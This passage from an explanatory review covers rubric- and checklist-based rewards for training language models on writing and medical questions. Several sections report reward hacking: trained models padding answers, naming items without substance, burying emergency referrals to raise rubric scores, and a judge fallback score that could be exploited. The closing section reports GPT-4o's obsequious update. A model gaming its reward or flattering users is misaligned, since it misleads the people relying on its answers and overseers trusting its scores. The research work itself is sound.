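*Writer-R1* is the strongest example for the opposing view. Its developers had an LLM, Qwen3-32B, write new criteria for every request instead of using a fixed list. The model first proposes 15 to 20 dimensions, at least half of them specific to the request. It then merges or drops them until five to eight remain, and finally describes each level of performance. The same model scores each text, and the reward is the total points divided by the maximum.

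The writing model receives the criteria before it starts. The developers trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, first on about 15,000 requests, each paired with the highest-scoring of five sample answers, and then by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more. The main test, WritingBench, contains 1,000 requests on subjects ranging from finance to literature. A small model trained as a critic scores the answers against criteria written for each request.

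| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.681 |
| Trained on sample answers, without criteria | 0.725 |
| Criteria written in one step, sample answers only | 0.719 |
| Criteria written in one step, plus reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Criteria written in three steps, sample answers only | 0.816 |
| Criteria written in three steps, plus reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

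Criteria written in one step were no better than none when the model trained only on sample answers. The three-step criteria added 0.091, about twice the later gain from reinforcement learning. How the criteria are written therefore matters a great deal, and a failure like that of Zou and Xu's tree may be due more to its particular design than to the use of criteria in general.

Four experts also marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.592 to 0.741, gains close to the critic's. The experts used the same criteria as the LLM judges and added them up in the same way, so their marks confirmed that the models met the criteria better. They were not asked which text they would rather read.

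The gains are also less certain for literature than for other writing. The critic's score for the 4-billion-parameter model on literature and art rose from 0.64 to 0.84 after training, above the 0.79 for LongWriter-Zero, a model eight times its size. But when three general LLMs judged the same category, two of them scored LongWriter-Zero higher, and all three gave the 4-billion-parameter model its lowest score there. The trained model still beat the untrained version with every judge, but training helped less on literature and art, where the qualities are hardest to list.

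### What the leaderboards compare

WritingBench ranks the 8-billion-parameter Writer-R1 first, at 0.871, ahead of far larger models such as Kimi K2, at 0.859. The comparison favours Writer-R1, which received a set of criteria with each request. When the developers had DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revise its answers using feedback on criteria from the same source, its score rose from 0.796 to 0.864, level with the 4-billion-parameter Writer-R1. DeepSeek could revise each answer up to four times, so its score is not strictly comparable with Writer-R1's. Still, much of a model's lead in such a ranking may come from being told what good answers contain, and most people who ask for a story will not provide that information.

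On HelloBench, a test of long texts that uses its own scoring program, the gains were much smaller, at 0.059 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.051 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The trained models also wrote about 23% and 18% more words than the untrained ones. The extra words could account for part of Writer-R1's improvement over the untrained models, but length alone does not explain why it beat its rivals, since some of them wrote far more and scored lower.

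## What happens when models are trained on summed criteria

A model trained on summed criteria writes thousands of answers and learns from the ones that score best. It is therefore likely to find any easy way to raise its score without improving its answers, much as editors did when they split sentences to lower a readability grade.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. A strong LLM reads a question and a reference answer, writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question alone, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then writes 16 answers to the question, and another LLM judges each answer against the criteria. A program turns each judgement into a reward between 0 and 1. An algorithm called GRPO compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model to make answers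 with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO uses only the differences between the rewards, so a criterion that all 16 answers meet has no effect on the adjustment.

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning criteria into a reward. In the first, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and the program takes a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the second, the judge reads the answer alongside the whole list and gives one holistic rating from 1 to 10, with the list serving as a reminder of what to look for.

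One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, whose weights add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer does the calculation correctly and explains why doctors should correct only part of the problem at first, but recommends 400 units when the reference answer says about 150. If it misses only that essential criterion, which has a weight of 1, it scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81, even though the question asked for the dose.

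Small details of the scoring can matter too. In *Writer-R1*, an answer gets a reward of 0.4 if the judge fails to return a usable score. A model whose answers usually scored less than that would get more reward by writing answers that the judge can't score.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. It scored 23.9% when the reward was a plain rating from 1 to 10, 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge rated the answer against the whole list of criteria. Overall, rating against the whole list worked better than summing the criteria, which the researchers found could be brittle. As Dawes would expect, removing the importance labels did not lower the score (38.8%, against 37.2% with them).

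A HealthBench score is itself a sum over criteria, and the same LLM, GPT-4o-mini, judged answers in both training and the main tests. Better evidence comes from science, where models trained on rubrics also did better on multiple-choice questions, which don't need a judge.

### Checklists against reward models

The usual alternative to a rubric is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give any answer a single score. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues compared the two in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). To write each checklist, they had small models answer a user's instruction and asked a larger model to list all the ways the answers could fail. The larger model then scored new answers from 0 to 100 on each item, with help from a program when an item could be checked exactly, and they took a weighted average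 as the total. For each instruction, they took two answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the one with the higher total.

The table shows four of the five tests. FollowBench measures the share of instructions the model followed completely, and InfoBench measures the share of separate requirements it met. The last two measure the share of the model's answers that beat a GPT-4 model's answers overall.

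| Source of the training signal | FollowBench | InfoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| LLM judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved the model on every test. It did best on tests that count how many requirements an answer meets, much as the checklist does. On AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers, the Skywork reward model won by a wide margin, and it still won after a correction for length (41.5 against 37.1).

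The reward models were also better at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On the harder conversations in one test, the checklist scores picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time and Skywork 89.9%. But training on Skywork made the model worse at following detailed instructions, so a score that better predicts overall preferences can still be a worse reward for some purposes.

In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues dealt with this by adding the same holistic rating of relevance and tone to every checklist, with the maximum weight. It covers whether the response addresses the request without unnecessary material and suits the context, "whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality".

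### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more serious failure. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, rewarding it with the weighted sum of 20 to 30 criteria per question. They then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage, the ordinary score, uses the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

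Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which was not to bury the emergency referral in a long answer.

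These scores came from an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). But the measured fall depends on the judge. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28.

### Why the easy points win

Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, both within the one-point change that paraphrasing alone produced. A developer could run the same check on any rubric for tone, for instance by adding a stock expression of sympathy to a cold letter.

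The underlying problem is that points from easy items can make up for missing an important one. Suppose a rubric has one key item worth 3 points, such as telling the parent when to go to hospital, and seven easy ones worth 1 point each, such as mentioning fluids. Answer A meets the key item and three of the easy ones and scores 6. Answer B misses the key item but meets all seven easy ones and scores 7. A model that often gets the key item wrong can therefore make up for the lost points by mentioning more things.

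The key item and the three easy ones that A met can instead form one group, which earns 6 points only if the answer meets all four. The other four items stay as they were.

| | Key item | Easy items in the group | Other easy items | Sum | Score with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | met | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer B | missed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Answer C | met | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 | 4 |

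Scoring the items as a group ranks A above B and changes how much the model gains by improving. If it already meets the three easy items, it gains 6 points instead of 3 by learning to meet the key item. If it meets the key item only one time in ten, it gains an average of 0.6 points instead of 1 by adding the last missing easy item.

Answer C meets the key item and misses only one easy one, but it gets the same group score as B, which got the most important thing wrong. A rule like this works well only if every item in the group is indispensable.

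### Groups and failure clauses

The ProRubric method has an LLM sort the criteria for each question into two to five groups before training. In medicine, the groups roughly follow the stages of a consultation. The LLM rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. The judge then gives one yes-or-no verdict per group.

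For example, one patient reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria, including one worth 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and one worth 7 for describing whiplash. ProRubric turns them into four groups, covering emergency recognition, possible causes, tests and clear communication. Emergency recognition is worth 59 of the 233 points, and an answer that presents the situation as non-urgent gets none of those 59.

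Unlike a penalty, a failure clause can't be offset by points earned elsewhere in the group. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar rule for questions about images, where a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for all the positive criteria.

To find out what caused the fall in appropriateness, the researchers trained more versions of the model, each with one part of the reward changed. The results are averages over three training runs.

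| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, unchanged, in groups that must all be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
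| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and rating the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Shorter answers and heavier weights recovered almost nothing. Extra weight on the key item would have put A ahead of B in the example above, but the model would still have scored a little higher with each easy item it added.

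The lower rows of the table are too close together to rank, since repeated runs of the same method differed by several points. ProRubric did no better than a single rating of the whole list, and a version that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on strict groups. In all of these methods, no small criterion earns points by itself.

A judge who gives one rating for the whole list can also mark an answer down for rambling, even if no criterion mentions it. ProRubric also has judges consider the answer as a whole to some extent, because its instructions for writing descriptions ask for ones that a judge can apply only after reading the whole answer, not by looking for a keyword.

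None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. The group scores are still added up, so extra material can still earn points, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters. ProRubric scored slightly lower than the plain sum on a research-question test that rewards broad coverage.

Training on sample answers without any reward did better than all of them on appropriateness, at 66.3, and matched ProRubric's score on HealthBench. Each sample had the highest rubric score of six answers, so a summed score may do less harm when it only chooses among existing answers. The quality of the samples may also explain the result. The method also lowered the model's accuracy on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

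Other researchers keep the separate criteria but replace the addition with other ways of combining them. *Focal Reward* (2026) studies the combining rule separately, holding the rubric and judge fixed. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) apply a statistical model of the kind used in exams. It treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence of one underlying quality and gives more influence to criteria that separate the current answers well. This gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder medical and science criteria. The method assumes Dawes's condition, that meeting a criterion always points towards higher quality.

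### The opposite result for writing

The researchers also trained a separate model with summed criteria for science, dialogue and writing. Two LLM judges then compared pairs of answers from the untrained and trained models without a rubric. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
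| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, the judges almost always preferred the model trained on summed criteria. Out of 300 pairs, DeepSeek never chose the untrained model's text and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 4 times. The trained model also scored higher on two writing benchmarks, and its appropriateness rose by 16 points on a general test that measures, among other things, whether a response avoids repetition and suits the user. This measure fell in the other three subjects. Summing clearly helped in writing, but it was not the best method there either, since ProRubric raised appropriateness by 24 points.

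No human judged these texts. The two LLM judges disagreed completely about science, because DeepSeek rated the longer answers as worth their length and GPT-5.6-luna did not, so an LLM's overall preference is not a neutral standard. Their agreement about writing is more reassuring, but both could favor full, polished prose that human readers would find tiresome.

It is still unclear why writing improved, but the criteria may be part of the reason. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much reward as adding real content. In writing it earned 7% as much, a gain too small to distinguish from zero, so a model trained on the writing criteria had to add real content to earn more points.

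The researchers also suggest that the writing model may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but their test provides little support for this. When they added similar amounts of material to answers in each way, the reward was about the same in medicine and science, and the small differences in reward for writing could have come from differences in length.

Two other explanations seem plausible. The untrained model had its lowest appropriateness score in writing, at 38.9, so even a crude list may have taught it to include things it often left out. Writing tasks also seldom have one decisive item, like an emergency referral that a parent might miss in a longer answer, so an extra paragraph may only make a story dull. If the second explanation is right, the result may not extend to a condolence letter or an apology, where one wrong sentence can spoil the rest.

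Writing criteria can also target hollow text directly. *POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories using a rubric that includes predictability and cliché. The paper prefers a rubric to a reward model, which it says reduces writing quality to a single number. A rubric reward also ends up as a single number, but a developer can see which scores went into it.

### Rubrics that leave things out

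A team at Scale AI had found the same reversal in medicine a few months earlier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) blame the contents of the rubric more than the summing of criteria. They first isolated the training judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of three stronger LLMs. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

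The strong judge did not solve the problem. The three stronger LLMs preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

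Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 12,956 criteria by what they reward. About 90% of the weight went to including content, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the second than before. It is easy to list what an answer should mention but hard to list every way it can go wrong. For tone, "expresses sympathy" is a simple criterion to write, but nobody could list every phrase that makes sympathy sound insincere.

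This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They trained each version of the model only once, and all the judges were LLMs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes their explanation, because changing only how the criteria were combined recovered part of the loss. But another of its experiments supports their explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, for whether the answer responds to the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the summed reward, almost as much as grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric.

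Missing criteria and summing therefore both seem to contribute to the loss, but together they don't explain all of it. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the added criterion, because that criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used to measure the result. Like the item that Viswanathan and colleagues added to their checklists, the added criterion is close to an overall judgement of the answer.

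### Criteria that are too small

Rubric writers usually try to make each criterion test one thing. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) argue in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that following this rule literally makes the reward worse, and that a criterion should be the smallest unit that is still meaningful. Otherwise, they say, training can push a model towards confidently wrong answers that look much like correct ones.

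For example, a customer needs to know that her refund will arrive by Friday. If the rubric splits this into "mentions the refund" and "gives a date", a reply that promises the refund by the wrong day gets full marks. That reply would get no marks under a single criterion that names the correct day. Grouping criteria after the rubric has been written has much the same effect.

The authors work for Surge AI, a data vendor, so they have a commercial interest in showing that expert-written rubrics are worth paying for. They did not test the claim about size separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 expert criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met. On new tasks of the same kind, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about level with a model some 60 times larger that had not had this training. The model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1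 points on two tests written by other teams.

These are good results for a plain sum, though they come from a single training run. They fit the pattern in the checklist experiments, because the tasks again tested how well the model followed detailed instructions. Business writing made up 39% of the training tasks and creative writing 6%. The researchers read a sample of answers from before and after training and saw no general decline in quality, but they report no overall ratings.

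Judges also make mistakes with large criteria. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, about a third of the wrongly credited criteria required two things when the answer contained only one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for errors like these during training by scoring the same answers with a stronger judge from a different model family and tracking whether the gap between the two judges' scores grows.

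Mehta and colleagues try to catch judging errors earlier. Whoever writes a criterion marks a sample response and compares that verdict with the judge's. The writer then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to the words "his heart". The writer had to explain in the criterion that alliteration meant the poetic device of repeating stressed opening consonants.

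## Designs that combine criteria with overall judgements, references and examples

Training on a plain sum of criteria made medical answers worse, and grouping the criteria or rating the whole list at once only partly fixed this. Other designs keep the list but add, for example, an overall rating, a model answer, marked examples or a second response for the grader to compare.

### An overall rating as one more item

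The smallest change is to add an overall rating. The grader marks the items as before and also rates the whole response from 0 to 10. The program divides that rating by 10, multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to the sum.

Take the six-item rubric for condolence messages. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Nell writes her a heartfelt letter that runs to 150 words and offers no help, so it meets four of the items. The office notice meets all six. Readers rate the warmth of Nell's letter at 9 out of 10 and the office's at 2. The totals depend on the weight of that rating:

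| Weight of the warmth rating | Nell | Office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 / 6 = 0.67 | 6 / 6 = 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.9 / 7 = 0.70 | 6.2 / 7 = 0.89 |
| 4 | 7.6 / 10 = 0.76 | 6.8 / 10 = 0.68 |

Nell scores higher than the office once the weight passes about 2.9. A developer can't work out the right weight from the items, so someone has to choose it or fit it to readers' choices between letters.

Adding the rating can also count the same thing twice. Suppose the rating has a weight of 4, and readers would have rated Nell's letter one point higher, at 10 out of 10, if she had offered help. Leaving out the offer then loses her one point for the item and another 0.4 through the rating. The offer is worth 1.4 points, while the word limit, which hardly affects warmth, is still worth 1, so the weights printed on the rubric are no longer the real ones. A developer can find the offer's real weight by adding an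 offer to the letter and seeing how much the total rises.

Researchers disagree about how much overlap between criteria matters. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* advises removing overlapping criteria because they can distort the total score. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have an LLM write criteria from five viewpoints, including a user's and a linguist's, and delete only exact duplicates. They argue that if several viewpoints produce similar criteria, the point is probably important. That is reasonable, but a developer could also merge the similar criteria and explicitly give the result more weight.

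Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested combining a checklist with an overall rating in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. GPT-5 wrote weighted criteria for each request in advance, and a judge marked each criterion yes (1 point), part (0.5) or no (0). The judge separately rated the whole response from 0 to 10. If the request included requirements a program could check, such as a word limit, the pass rate on those checks became a third score. The table shows how well different combinations of these scores ranked responses on the RewardBench v2 benchmark, with two LLMs as judges.

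| Scores used | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3-30B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria only | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Overall rating only | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Criteria and overall rating | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| Both, plus program checks | 85.1 | 78.1 |

Both judges did best when they combined criteria with an overall rating. When they used only one method, the newer judge did better with an overall rating and the older one with criteria. The test covers maths, safety, factual accuracy and precise instructions, so it provides little evidence about tone.

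Combining the two helped much less when Weng and colleagues used the scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write. The model's score on WritingBench rose from 50.4 to 53.2 with the overall rating alone, 57.9 with the criteria alone and 58.4 with both. The difference between the last two is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same method. Training with an existing reward model worked as well (58.7). WritingBench itself scores texts against criteria, which may favour training on criteria.

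Weng and colleagues say their overall rating covers the quality that the criteria miss. But the judge that gives this rating isn't shown the criteria, so it can't identify what they miss.

### Overall scores that multiply the sum

An overall score can also scale the total instead of adding to it. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, have the judge score each answer's relevance, coherence and concision between 0 and 1. They take the lowest of the three, Q, and calculate

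reward = rubric score × (1 + Q) / 2

Suppose a padded answer has a rubric score of 0.9 and scores 0.9 for relevance, 0.9 for coherence and 0.2 for concision. Q is the lowest of the last three scores, so good coherence can't make up for padding. With a Q of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.6 and the reward is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. A focused answer with a rubric score of 0.7 and a Q of 0.9 gets a higher reward of 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67. But the multiplier never falls below one half, so an answer that meets every criterion but is wholly off the point gets the same reward as one that meets half the criteria and has perfect scores for relevance, coherence and concision.

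Fan and Yoon also limit the rubric score according to how well evidence supports the answer's claims. They had found that judges often credit content that isn't there. One criterion required the answer to ask where a patient lived, and the judge marked it as met although the answer only said that guidelines differ between regions. To measure the problem, they had GPT-5.5 delete the required content from 1,000 answers that had received credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, so the judges did notice the missing required content, but only in a minority of cases.

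MetaRubric scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. The same check might help with tone, where a judge could easily mark "responds to what the person said" as met because of a stock phrase.

The method beat ordinary training on a fixed rubric in all 21 comparisons, which covered medical questions and dental X-rays. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once, and their ablation study, which removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, never removed the multiplier. The gains therefore can't be credited to the overall scores. Nobody in the study rated tone. The judge marks the criteria and the three overall qualities in a single request, so its marks for either could influence the other (a halo effect). Weng and colleagues avoid this by asking for the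 overall rating separately.

### Criteria about how the parts work together

Weng and colleagues try to have GPT-5 write criteria that capture some of how a text works as a whole. For creative writing, they instruct it to make at least half the criteria about relationships within the text, not the presence of an element. A criterion might ask whether characters behave differently after a turning point, or whether the ending responds to something set up earlier in the story. They also tell GPT-5 to avoid vague items such as "beautiful language" and to turn style into specific features that a judge can check.

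These criteria work like "the tone suits the narrator", which made it possible to rank the four versions of a story that no sum of plain features could rank. They partly answer Zou and Xu's objection that weighted sums leave out interactions. Zou and Xu also object that a rubric fixes its dimensions in advance, while good creative work can have merits that nobody anticipated. Writing new criteria for each request doesn't meet that objection, because GPT-5 writes them before any response exists.

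Training with the full system raised four models' scores by 2.9 to 20.4 points on a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1. Of these results, this one is the most relevant to style, but it doesn't show the effect of the criteria about relationships, because Weng and colleagues did not compare them with simpler ones. Another team's rubric-trained version of one of the four models scored almost the same as theirs on that test (82.1 against 82.6).

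Such criteria are also harder to mark. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* points out that judges can assess format and length almost without error but are less reliable on tone and helpfulness. A developer who therefore gave unreliable items less weight would shift points from tone to format, which would be a mistake if tone is what readers care about.

### A reference response

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) deals with questions about images. Its judge reads the question, the answer, one criterion and a reference text for that criterion, then awards 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge doesn't see the image, so the reference text has to supply the facts.

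References have proved useful for medical questions and fact-checking, where a good answer must contain particular information. But matching a reference is a poor sign of quality in tone. If Dan's letter were the reference, the score would have the same faults as the checklist item about recalling something particular. A model trained on that score might learn to write every condolence letter the way Dan did, and chatbots' supportive replies already follow a template.

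A reference for a single criterion is less risky. For "makes an offer that is easy to accept", the reference could be Dan's offer to collect the children, and the judge would compare only the offers. Several references in different styles would also help show that no particular wording is required. The experiments described here used references for facts and did not test either idea.

### Exemplars that fix what a mark means

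Rubrics more often define scores with written descriptions than with examples, and descriptions leave some scores undefined. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a 100-point Korean rubric with 16 criteria, each with descriptions for certain scores. Creative content earns 10 points for "yes" and 0 for "no", so one subjective decision determines a tenth of the total. In one phase of the study, 47 of 1,440 scores fell between the described levels, which the rubric doesn't define.

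For "sounds warm", a developer could give the judge three condolence messages with agreed marks, such as 1 for the office notice, 3 for a kind but conventional card and 5 for Dan's letter. Dan's letter and the notice make a useful pair because they have identical answers on the six items, so the difference in their marks must come from something else. If every warm example contained a memory and every cold one lacked it, the judge might score messages only on whether they contain a memory.

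Examples have helped LLM judges mark essays and individual questions about stories, so they have been tested on tasks closer to judging writing quality than references have. But most of this evidence is about agreement with human markers. It doesn't show what happens when a model is trained against a judge that uses examples, and the model could learn to treat a fixed set of three examples as a template, as it could with a single reference.

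### Comparing two responses with criteria in view

In guided comparison, the judge reads two responses and a list of things to consider, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Weng and colleagues used this method to check their results. For each of 150 requests, 100 of them from writing tests, three people without special training compared a model's responses from before and after it was trained. Their list covered instruction following, completeness, coherence, accuracy, helpfulness and writing quality, with no formula for combining them.

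The majority preferred the trained model's response in 50.7% of cases and the untrained model's in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. Four LLM judges saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and conflicting choices counted as a tie. A majority of these judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases. Reversing the order prevents a preference for the first response from affecting the result, but it doesn't remove a preference for longer responses.

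Weng and colleagues describe a system called OpenRS that writes new criteria for each pair of responses during training, so the criteria can address the difference that matters between those two. The disadvantage, in their view, is that responses to the same request no longer face the same standard. One response might beat a second on clarity, the second beat a third on detail, and the third beat the first on tone.

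Comparison also has no fixed standard, so the best of several cold letters still wins. Scores can have the same problem if a program rescales them within each group of responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* warns that rescaling alone could give a response full credit even when every response in its group fails an essential criterion.

### Criteria taken from a better and a worse response

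*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria from what one response lacks compared with another. Four strong models first answer a question, and an LLM extracts the main points of their answers. It then rewrites the question as a specific scenario whose core answer is one or two of those points. Next, the LLM compares a strong model's response with one from the model in training and lists what the weaker response lacks. It adds any explicit requirements in the question and splits broad criteria into narrow ones. Critical criteria have a weight of 3 and optional ones a weight of 1.

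The final reward is 70% the score on these criteria and 30% the score on general criteria, such as safety and formatting. The developers keep only questions on which the untrained model meets between 20% and 50% of the criteria, because the model learns nothing from a question that every response passes or fails.

Zhang and colleagues prefer criteria that contain the knowledge needed to mark them. "Explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding" is easy to check, but "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" requires the judge to know the correct explanation already. By this standard "sounds warm" is a weak criterion. Comparing Dan's letter with the office's would suggest replacing it with something like "shares a memory of the father", but then the note from a colleague who never met him would again lose marks.

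QUBRIC has been tested on creative writing, where it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on that part of ArenaHard, which compares whole responses, from 51.6 to 58.9. Rubric training on the original questions gave a score of 51.2, so most of the gain seems to depend on rewriting the questions. This may limit the method for tone, because a request for a condolence letter has no core answer to build a scenario around. The model also became slightly worse at following strict formats, scoring 82.3 against 84.0.

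For a shopping assistant, criteria written for each question raised an LLM's overall rating of helpfulness from 55.1 to 67.6 and an itemised score from 70.7 to 76.5. They also led to duplicate recommendations and invented product identifiers. Adding the general criteria largely fixed these faults, an improvement customers would probably notice, but the overall rating barely changed, at 67.8, and the itemised score fell slightly to 75.3.

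### Cost, auditing and gaming

Scoring 16 responses to one request against ten criteria takes 160 calls to the judge if a developer asks about each criterion separately. The table below shows how each design changes that number, the easiest way for a model to raise its score without writing better, and what researchers have tested.

| Design | Requests to the judge | Easiest way to game it | Tested on |
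|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating added | 176 | Polished prose that impresses the judge | Writing and general questions |
| Overall scores multiply the sum | 16, as in MetaRubric | Full coverage, since half the reward is safe | Medicine only |
| Criteria about relationships | 160 | Mechanical callbacks to earlier details | Creative writing, as part of a larger system |
| Reference response | 160 | Copying the reference's content and wording | Medicine, law and images |
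| Exemplars | 160 | Copying surface features of the best example | Essays, stories and chemistry answers |
| Guided comparison | 240, with each pair in both orders | Length | Writing and general questions |
| Criteria from two responses | 160 | Mentioning whatever stronger models mention | Creative writing and shopping |

None of the experiments measured empathy as felt by the person receiving it. The counts also leave out preparation, such as agreeing on marks for exemplars or collecting answers from four strong models. Judging can slow training. In Weng and colleagues' system, each training step took 80% longer than with simple rules. Using a faster judge and running it while the model was still writing cut the increase to 8%, but the judge needed its own hardware.

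An itemised score is easier to audit than an overall one because a reviewer can see which item lost the point, but the weights still need checking. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, calculate how much of the maximum score a response keeps if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. In the condolence example, if warmth has a weight of 4, a letter with no warmth keeps 60%. They also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave less essential criteria more weight than more essential ones. Five LLM-simulated experts judged how essential each criterion was, and the tasks were professional and computing work.

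One list of nine rubric faults includes both subjective language and missing criteria, so a rubric would be at fault whether it included an item for warmth or left it out. Adding an example is one way to keep the item and make it less ambiguous.

Auditing gets harder when the rubric changes during training. MetaRubric rewrote 45% of its criteria for one set of medical conversations. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final rubric alone, it recovered only 5% of the gain on the corresponding test. A reviewer who saw only the final rubric would therefore know little about what had produced the original model.

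Criteria from a single viewpoint are easier to game. Fu and colleagues give the example of a request to analyse the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric from one viewpoint gave credit for listing companies, so an answer that covered a few of them briefly could pass. The five-viewpoint rubric gave credit for admitting that the task was impractical and proposing a narrower one. With this method, LLM judges were 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points more accurate at picking the better of two responses, depending on the model and test. A similar method might help with tone, for example by adding the viewpoint of the bereaved person.

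### The GPT-4o update

An overall check can also stay outside the score, with people deciding whether to release a model. A case from OpenAI shows what can happen when such a check has too little influence. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, had become obsequious after an update in late April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update.

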